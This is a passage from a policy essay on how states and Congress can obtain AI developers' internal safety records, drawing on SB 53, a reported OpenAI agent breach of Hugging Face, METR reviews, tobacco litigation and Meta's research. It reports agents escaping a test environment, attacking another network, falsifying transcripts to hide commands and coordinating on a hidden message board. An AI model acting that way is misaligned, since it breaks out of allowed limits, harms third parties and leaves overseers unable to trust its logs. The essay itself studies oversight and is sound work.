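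SB 53 might also survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, and a short confidential summary is a small burden. In the climate case, the judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. The legislature anticipated this argument in SB 53 by finding that developers' voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient.

Anyone writing more detailed rules should distinguish between requiring facts and requiring opinions. New York's office would face much less legal risk if it required test scores, the number of times agents escaped and the share of code changes that humans review than if it required a full argument about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues want developers to present the strongest case against their own conclusions, which is excellent practice, but requiring it by law is risky. New York has the advantage of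 being outside the Ninth Circuit.

A subpoena for existing documents raises fewer of these problems because the company does not have to write a new opinion. So even if a court struck down SB 53's summary requirement, a state could still subpoena the underlying risk assessments in an investigation.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. By early December 2026 Congress had not done so for frontier AI, and SB 53 remained in force. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order put the department on the side of companies that oppose these laws, but it gave them no new defence, because a president cannot cancel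 a state law by executive order.

Developers currently have only a weak argument that state reporting conflicts with the federal arrangements of 2026. The federal review of new models is voluntary, and the White House accord is nonbinding. A company can take part in both and still send California a summary every three months. That would change if Congress passed a reporting law that overrode state requirements, or gave an agency the power to write such a rule.

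A federal law that displaced only state rules written specifically for AI would end the filings that SB 53 requires but probably leave Alabama's subpoena in force, because Alabama relied on a consumer-protection law that applies to every business. Developers would want Congress to block investigations of model safety under those general laws too.

Classified information is a separate and much firmer ground for refusal. A developer that receives classified results from the federal tests of models' hacking abilities cannot lawfully give them to a state official who lacks clearance, even under subpoena. It would still have to hand over its own unclassified tests of the same model.

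### One incident review, sorted

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer messages a manager that the environment for a hacking test is connected to the internet. Two days later, an agent escapes from the test and breaks into another company's network. The developer's engineers write an incident review to find out what went wrong and fix it, and a lawyer adds a section on possible legal claims. The lawyer writes a separate memo on whether SB 53 requires the developer to report the incident. A state then serves the developer with a subpoena like Alabama's.

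| Document | The company's best objection | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's message to the manager | The engineer copied a lawyer | Produce it |
| Engineer's later email asking the lawyer whether the law requires a report | Privilege | Withhold the email and list it, but produce the original message |
| Test logs | Trade secrets and the cost of searching | Produce them, with limits on who may read them |
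| Engineers' incident review | Privilege and work product | Produce the facts, causes and fixes, and redact the legal section |
| Lawyer's notes of interviews with staff | Privilege and work product | Withhold and list them, though the state can question the same staff |
| Lawyer's memo on SB 53 | Privilege | Withhold and list it |

The incident review would probably cause the most argument. The company might say that its lawyers directed the whole project because it expected to be sued. If engineers used the review to repair the test environment, the state could answer, as Capital One's customers did, that the company would have needed the review anyway. A company that wanted to protect its legal analysis should have put it in a separate document from the start.

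Alabama's definition of a document includes earlier drafts of the review. The company would have to produce a draft that engineers had shared among themselves, but could usually withhold the lawyer's comments on it. If the draft mentioned the engineer's warning and the final version did not, investigators would ask who removed the warning.

The state might then try to obtain the memo. Suppose the company had sworn to the state that it had received no warning, and a manager had asked the lawyer to help write that answer. The engineer's message would show that the answer was false, and the two drafts would suggest that somebody knew it was. The state could use that evidence to ask a judge to read the memo privately and decide whether the crime-fraud exception applied.

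## Redaction, secrecy and checking what was handed over

A government that obtains a developer's records has to determine who else may read them and whether it received everything it asked for. Who may read them depends largely on the law used to demand the records. If the FTC obtains a test log by civil investigative demand, the public cannot get it from the agency, but a congressional committee that obtained the same log could publish it.

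### Who may read the documents

California protects SB 53 filings more strictly than most business records. The statute's text, on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts both developers' filings and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share employees' reports and incident reports with other public bodies, including "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list omits the risk of exposing the employee. "Appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own, so the law gives no clear authority to send a report to Alabama or New York.

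Documents that an attorney general obtains by subpoena fall under each state's general public-records rules instead. Those rules usually let the state withhold records of an open investigation, but often protect less once the investigation ends. States in a joint investigation normally sign a confidentiality agreement before they share evidence, but the agreement cannot override a public-records law. A journalist or competitor can therefore request the documents from the participating state with the weakest exemptions. A company negotiating with the lead state has good reason to ask which other states will get copies.

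Congress gave firmer protection to material the FTC obtains in its investigations. The agency can share it with a state attorney general who certifies that it will stay confidential and be used only for law enforcement. The agency can't withhold it from a congressional committee, but must tell the company about the committee's request.

Congressional committees have the most freedom to publish. Public-records law does not apply to Congress, and a company cannot sue members for putting a trade secret in a hearing record. Documents can also become public when an authority sues and files them in court, unless the company persuades a judge to seal them.

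### Public requests to federal agencies

Many federal agencies have no special secrecy law like the FTC's. If the White House's Super Intelligence Force builds its planned breach-reporting system in such an agency, the Freedom of Information Act will govern public requests for the reports. The Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

For decades, when companies had been required to submit information, most courts let an agency withhold it under this exemption only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily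 keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

A frontier developer could meet this test for most of its unpublished research, because it already keeps the results private and an agency that wants voluntary reports will promise secrecy. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial information, which weakens any argument by a journalist that findings about danger to the public are not. A 2016 amendment may help the journalist more. It lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, though judges disagree about how much this adds for business information.

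### Dangerous details in government files

A description of what a company's monitoring misses would help an attacker, and the share of computing power each project gets would help a competitor. Government offices do not always keep sensitive information safe. In 2022 California's Department of Justice, run by the attorney general, accidentally published personal data on about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits. In January 2024 hackers broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency in charge found no evidence of theft but could not rule out that the hackers had seen the assessments.

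Attackers also target independent evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Officials can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive records on the company's premises and taking away only notes, but then they have no copy to compare with later versions. The company could solve this by giving them a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes to describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

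### Signs that something is missing

A log of withheld documents can reveal gaps in a search. For example, OpenAI's staff discussed a monitoring alert on 27 June. If neither the documents OpenAI produced nor its log included a message from that day, Alabama's lawyers would know the search had missed something. But a log lists only what the search found, so it would not include documents from a database that nobody searched.

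Alabama's sworn statement gives the state a person to question about the search, and the threat of prosecution discourages lying. The statement is much less effective against honest mistakes. An Anthropic employee could have sincerely sworn in July that there were three incidents. A company can also leave the worst fact out of an otherwise accurate account, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

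Interviews help because staff know how the company stores its records. An engineer can tell investigators that a team discussed a test in a chat channel the lawyers never searched. Investigators usually learn more by holding these interviews before they agree on search terms.

Records kept outside the company are better evidence of gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems, and an investigator could look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. An event with no match would mean a transcript was missing or incomplete, or an agent had altered it.

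An authority can also test the company's search method by checking whether it finds incidents the authority already knows about. Anthropic reports that its wider search of 481 million transcripts found its four known incidents again. Missing one would have cast doubt on any claim that there were no others. Finding all four is only modest reassurance, because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner and another kind of incident might look quite different.

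### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, the agents' misconduct in training since May, and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

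The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

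The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the improvised message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less complete account based on records that the company had chosen.

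They also checked the final set themselves by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although most transcripts were missing small pieces. A regulator could use this method on almost any large collection of records that refer to one another.

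About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The investigators found that all of these were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. Government reviewers could have another company's model repeat part of the analysis.

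OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators write that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the exercise as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's own analysis. It adds that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

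Senator Blumenthal complained that the investigators received data on a single week. He was nearly right, because almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The longer period that Representative Casar gave was the review's official scope. The investigators thought the review set an excellent precedent, and it produced a detailed account of what the agents did that week. But a state attorney general could not have learned from it whether managers had ignored earlier warnings.

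### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For their October review of Anthropic's August risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for outside evaluators, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the catastrophic risk from misalignment low. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards and training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

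Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led those who saw them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This makes redaction decisions difficult, because detailed examples of a monitoring system's weaknesses are often the most useful part of a report to an attacker, but a regulator that agreed to do without them could easily become too confident in the system.

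METR had much more access for its work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

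The public can check only part of the case for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In the published benchmark analysis, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. Readers who find the lower estimate more convincing cannot see the redacted evidence, which might change their minds.

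Unpublished material also changed the meaning of Anthropic's own report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. METR had read the private version when it judged that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

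Trade secrecy is a reasonable reason to keep some of this from competitors, but a weak reason to keep it from a government that can protect it. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which an investigator could use to decide what to request. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

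METR's statements about redaction are worth copying. Its terms with Anthropic let METR disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. Readers can therefore give the November conclusions less weight without guessing how many redactions there were. A state could require the same statement whenever a developer publishes an outside review.

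#### How independent METR is

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to AI companies. METR discloses such ties, and shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff.

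The November assessment partly answers Gyges on independence, since METR published conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. But Gyges is right about authority. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. A bank cannot cancel part of an examination, because the law gives its supervisors access. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

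### Reports from staff

An employee may know about a study that appears in no log and that no outside reviewer thought to request, and SB 53 protects some employees who report what they know. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

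"Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a suppressed finding may not qualify. Late amendments excluded contractors, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomes the law's secure reporting channels, but argues that its limits on who may report and what they may report could discourage employees with reasonable concerns.

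California's older whistleblower law fills some of these gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the older law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 adds protection for reports of serious danger even if the company has broken no rule. This matters for frontier AI because much of the dangerous conduct staff might see is legal.

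Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. These summaries make it harder for executives to claim later that they weren't told, and investigators can request them specifically. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature.

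#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides' accounts, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

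Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged it to keep its promise to allow outside monitors.

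Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. An outsider would need the policy, the messages and OpenAI's agreement with METR to judge the case, and none of these is public.

Contact with METR was so sensitive because an evaluator without legal powers depends on the company's staff. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems, so they needed employees to explain how the company had compiled the data and what else existed. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what an outsider learns about its unreleased models. But employees who fear dismissal for answering too fully will answer narrowly, and the evaluator may never learn that relevant transcripts exist.

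SB 53 offers little help here because its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators, even those the developer has invited in. A covered employee who thinks a developer is hiding a catastrophic risk therefore has clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling an evaluator such as METR. California could add outside evaluators to the list, at least for information within the scope of the evaluation.

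## Tobacco: from leaked papers to a statutory duty to submit research

American cigarette companies kept research on smoking from the public and the government for decades, sometimes for more than 40 years. A paralegal's leak exposed some of it in 1994, and a Minnesota lawsuit and a congressional subpoena exposed far more in 1998. In 2009 Congress required the companies to send new health research to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without waiting for a request. That duty is the closest legal model for making AI developers hand over their safety research, although the FDA has enforced little of it.

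### What company scientists found

In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists visited the American companies and reported that everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, except one person who did not work for a tobacco company. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote both documents in *Decades of Deceit*. They were Minnesota's lawyers in its case against the industry and chose quotations that helped them, but the quotations come from the companies' files.

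The companies publicly denied the link. In January 1954 most of them signed a newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", promising to fund research and cooperate with health authorities. They set up a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. They also denied that nicotine was addictive, although the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT), had written in 1963 that it was.

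Lawyers came to direct the research because the companies feared lawsuits from smokers. A scientist's statement that cigarettes caused disease could show a jury that the company had known of the danger. Lawyers therefore chose some of the Council's studies themselves, as "special projects". A proposal that the Council's scientific director disliked could become a "lawyers' special project", and the companies later claimed that the results were privileged. In 1978 Lorillard's chief executive complained that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its research to lawyers.

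The files contain examples of several kinds of suppressed research. The court-appointed official who reviewed them found it probable that the companies had agreed to avoid or limit research on smoking and health. Reynolds built an animal laboratory, the "mouse house", where early inhalation tests produced emphysema, but closed it in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds gave business reasons, but a BAT memo linked the closure to a complaint from the president of Philip Morris. Reynolds kept reports on cancer by its scientist Alan Rodgman in its lawyers' files for more than 40 years.

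Another Reynolds document discussed removing reports from the research files, or having their authors rewrite "objectionable" sections. According to the Minnesota Daily, a defence lawyer complained that the state was taking documents out of context. The complaint has some merit, because the document does not prove that anyone removed a report.

Motives can be hard to establish even when a company's internal files are public. Philip Morris ended a nicotine research programme in 1984 and dismissed its scientist Victor DeNoble. A later memo inferred that an unfavourable legal analysis had prompted this. But DeNoble lost his job in the spring, and the letter enclosing the analysis is dated that July. The lawyers may have given the same advice earlier, but the letter does not prove that they did.

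### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that defended Brown & Williamson, copied internal documents. After he left, he told the firm about them and threatened to seek damages for injuries he blamed on smoking. The firm sued him in September 1993, and a Kentucky court ordered him to return the papers and disclose nothing.

The House health subcommittee, chaired by Henry Waxman, was meanwhile investigating whether companies manipulated nicotine levels. On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. On 5 May Waxman wrote to Brown & Williamson that the subcommittee had "recently learned" of the company's nicotine research in the 1960s, and asked for the studies. Two days later newspapers began publishing stories based on the leaked papers. Federal prosecutors investigated the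 executives for perjury but charged none of them, partly because it is hard to prove that someone did not believe what they said.

Brown & Williamson obtained subpoenas ordering Waxman and another member of Congress, Ron Wyden, to let it inspect and copy the papers they had received. A federal judge cancelled the subpoenas in June. On appeal, in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams*, Silberman (1995) assumed that the papers were stolen and privileged but still ruled for the two members, because the Constitution protects Congress's legislative work from such demands. He doubted that Congress could always keep stolen property from its owner, but the company had asked only for copies and could not explain how copies would help protect its property or its privilege.

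According to University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*, a box of about 4,000 pages from a sender called "Mr. Butts" also reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave the pages to the university library, which opened them to the public. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them. One article in the issue, *Nicotine and addiction*, covered 22 years of internal research and comment on how nicotine affects the body.

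The leak had a large effect for its size, but the papers came mainly from one company and its British affiliates, and Williams had chosen which ones to copy. Investigators needed the industry's full files to learn how typical these papers were.

### Minnesota's lawsuit

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994. The companies offered the documents they had already produced in other cases. Minnesota refused the offer and eventually obtained about 35 million pages. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, produced more than four million in this case. Philip Morris had produced about 140,000 pages before and now produced more than six million.

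The companies resisted at each stage. Their lawyers claimed not to know what the state meant by "addictive" or "smoking and health". Philip Morris did not search all its foreign affiliates, one of which ran a laboratory in Cologne that did important biological research. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, called this "an egregious attempt to hide information".

Minnesota's most useful early victory was getting access to the companies' indexes of their own files. The companies' lawyers had compiled the indexes for earlier lawsuits, and Reynolds said its index had cost $90 million. Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers reading a page a minute would need nine years to review nine million pages. He ordered the companies to hand over the factual entries in the indexes, such as dates, authors, recipients and titles, but let them remove their lawyers' opinions. The companies appealed as far as the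 US Supreme Court and lost after 16 months. Minnesota could then see which documents existed and ask for specific ones, including some that the companies were withholding.

#### Sorting the privileged papers

The companies eventually claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the state had shown enough evidence of crime or fraud to challenge these claims. He cautioned that he had not found anyone guilty of either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. He also held that a manufacturer has a duty to study the hazards of its products whether or not anyone sues, so it cannot treat all such research as legal work.

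Reading every document would have taken one person more than six years, even when only about 150,000 were in dispute. Fitzpatrick instead had the documents sorted by subject, into categories such as scientific research, public statements and advertising. A court-appointed lawyer, Mark Gehan, read a random sample from each category and heard the companies' arguments. When the companies learned which documents were in the sample, they dropped their privilege claims on many of them. Gehan kept those documents in the sample, because removing them would have made the remaining claims look stronger than they were.

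The first group came from Liggett, a smaller company that had settled with the state and given up its own privilege claims. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,000 Liggett documents, and the court ordered them to produce 834. In February 1998 Gehan recommended the release of about 39,000 more from the other companies, roughly a sixth of those in dispute. Some had never been privileged, and others had lost their protection under the crime-fraud exception. Gehan did not require the state to prove that smokers had relied on the companies' statements, partly because Minnesota's consumer-protection laws did not. This is relevant to OpenAI because Alabama and California are also using consumer-protection law.

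The US Supreme Court refused on 6 April to delay the release, when the trial was already under way. The House Commerce Committee, chaired by Thomas Bliley, had subpoenaed the same documents in February, and on 22 April it posted nearly 39,000 of them online. *ON THE WEB...documents on web anger judge, lawyers* (McCallum, 1998) reported that the posting upset both the judge and the state's own lawyers. The judge had barred public release but had no power over Congress.

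American Tobacco never fully complied with court orders to produce research. The court fined it and its successor $500,000 in total. It also told the jury it could assume that the missing research was unfavourable, which was potentially a far more serious penalty. The industry settled on 8 May, before a verdict, and agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years. It also had to keep public document stores open in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now hosts millions of the industry's documents online, including the *Congressman Bliley Philip Morris Collection*.

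### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the industry in 1999 under a law written mainly for organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the main companies had run a fraudulent scheme for about 50 years. Blackstone Today (2009), a blog, quotes Kessler's finding that different companies had at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed scientific reports. They did so to protect their public positions, defend themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. She also found that they had withheld addiction research from the government, according to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*.

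Liggett was not liable. Kessler ordered the other defendants to keep publishing documents from lawsuits for 15 years and to give the government detailed marketing data for 10 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in May 2009.

The companies lost because they had made false public statements while holding research that showed otherwise. No general law had required them to give that research to the government. A company that had studied smoking and said nothing would have been much harder to sue.

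### Section 904

Congress created such a duty a month after the appeal. The Tobacco Control Act, signed on 22 June 2009, added section 904 to the main federal law on food and drugs. Section 904 requires manufacturers and importers to submit some research automatically and lets the FDA demand the rest.

| | Without a request: section 904(a)(4) | On request: section 904(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Effects of current or future products and their ingredients on health, the body or behaviour | The same effects, whether available technology could reduce the risk, and marketing research |
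| **Material** | All documents that relate to these effects | Any or all documents, including the underlying scientific information |
| **Date** | Created after 22 June 2009 | Any date |

Several phrases in the statute close loopholes that the tobacco companies had used. The automatic duty covers "future" products, so a company cannot keep a study private because it has not yet sold the product. The FDA's power to demand documents covers research that a company "conducted, supported, or possessed", which includes work by a foreign laboratory or an industry council. It also covers the underlying data, including results that never reach a final report. In the 1960s Reynolds told a scientist studying cancer-causing chemicals in smoke to leave the results in a laboratory notebook and not write a final report.

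A company that breaks section 904 cannot legally sell its products, because the law treats them as misbranded. The FDA must keep trade secrets confidential, so most of what it receives does not become public.

The FDA generally enforces the automatic duty only for documents created between 23 June and 31 December 2009, although a 2025 agency notice describes the duty as "immediate and ongoing". *Health Document Submission Requirements for Tobacco Products (Revised)* sets out this policy and tells companies to preserve later documents. A company that began selling e-cigarettes in 2015 may therefore have no documents that the FDA currently expects it to file. The FDA probably limits enforcement because of the volume of material, since "all documents" on health effects could include every relevant email.

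The FDA has been more purposeful in using its power to request documents. In 2010 it asked Reynolds and another company for research on dissolvable tobacco, including how young people perceived and used it. In April 2018 it ordered the e-cigarette maker Juul to hand over research and marketing documents that might explain the product's popularity with teenagers. That September, inspectors visited Juul's headquarters unannounced and took more than a thousand pages of documents.

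Neither part of section 904 requires a company to do a study. A company that avoids researching a question has nothing to submit on it, although other parts of the Act require evidence before a new product can go on sale.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in November 2025 that if AI companies were not open about the risks, they could end up like cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, makes a narrower comparison, of how large technology and tobacco companies fund academic research. OpenAI implicitly rejected the comparison with tobacco when it answered California's lawsuit by pointing to its published reports.

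Tobacco companies hid evidence that their products were already killing customers, whereas the worst harms from AI are predictions on which experts disagree. This makes fraud by AI developers harder to prove. A developer that publicly calls a risk low while some of its staff call it high may have sided with the others in an honest disagreement. Incident records are closer to the tobacco files because they concern facts about past events, such as whether OpenAI's agents escaped more than 80 times.

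But a government has more use for unpublished findings while it is still deciding how dangerous a new technology is than after it knows. Ciresi and colleagues point out that Rodgman's reports from the 1950s look fairly innocuous today. The reports would have mattered most when he wrote them, before the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

AI developers also publish far more about their products' dangers than tobacco companies did. Anthropic's risk reports have no real equivalent in the tobacco record before the lawsuits. But a company can warn the public in general terms and still withhold specific findings. By the 1980s, tobacco lawyers were arguing that everyone knew smoking was dangerous, while their clients still hid what they knew about nicotine. OpenAI had warned for years that AI could be dangerous, but its first account of the Hugging Face breach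 left out the warnings its staff had received in May and June.

The tobacco industry's files are uniquely open, and the European Environment Agency notes that the public has no comparable view inside most industries. The files therefore don't show that the tobacco industry was uniquely secretive. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet say whether their unpublished files would look better or worse than tobacco's.

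Copying section 904 directly would work badly for AI. Developers produce hundreds of millions of transcripts, many of which "relate to" safety. Some safety research would also be dangerous if it leaked, which is rarely true of research on the health effects of cigarettes.

A better law would combine the FDA's power to request documents with the indexes that helped Minnesota. Each quarter, a developer would file a confidential list of its safety studies, including unfinished and cancelled ones, with their titles, dates and authors' roles. Officials could then order any listed study and its underlying data. The list would be short enough for a small office to read, and it would let officials ask about research that no leak or news story had revealed. It would also be far quicker than litigation, since Minnesota took almost four years to get its documents, and by then some of the research was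 more than 40 years old.

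## Social media: internal studies of harm at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, employs researchers to study how its products affect users. Outsiders obtained some of their unpublished work through a leak in 2021, testimony by former staff in 2025, and lawsuits that reached trial in 2026. Most of it became public two to eight years after it was done, far sooner than the tobacco industry's research. It is harder to interpret than the tobacco research because it mainly concerns feelings and habits, which have many causes, and Meta disputes what several of the studies show.

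### The Instagram surveys

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (as Meta was then called), copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September. Slides about Instagram and teenagers' mental health attracted the most attention.

For a 2019 study, researchers interviewed 40 teenagers and surveyed about 2,500 in the United States and Britain about how Instagram affected the way they felt about themselves. About one in five said it made them feel worse, and a larger share said it made them feel better. In a second survey, researchers asked more than 22,000 users in several countries whether they had recently experienced any of 12 problems, such as loneliness or anxiety. They then asked those who had whether Instagram made the problem better or worse, or made no difference. Among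 teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse.

One internal slide summed this up as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that girls struggling with the other 11 problems more often said Instagram helped than hurt, and that some of the research relied on just 40 teenagers. The correction about the one-in-three figure was right and important. The point about sample size was fair to the interviews but not to the surveys.

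Neither survey could show whether Instagram caused harm, because a teenager may blame an app for a mood with another cause or fail to notice a real effect. But when a third of an affected group blames a product, the company has good reason to run an experiment.

In August 2021, before the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Facebook requesting its studies of young people's mental health. The company sent a six-page reply without any of the studies, and said it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion. The Journal reported on the studies a month later. The leak also led to legal action by states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened an investigation after the Journal's stories, and that 29 states sued Meta in 2023.

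### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's scientists had already worked with the survey firm Nielsen on an experiment code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook and reported how they felt. The researchers apparently planned to have a random sample of users stay off for a month, after shorter pilots. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result.

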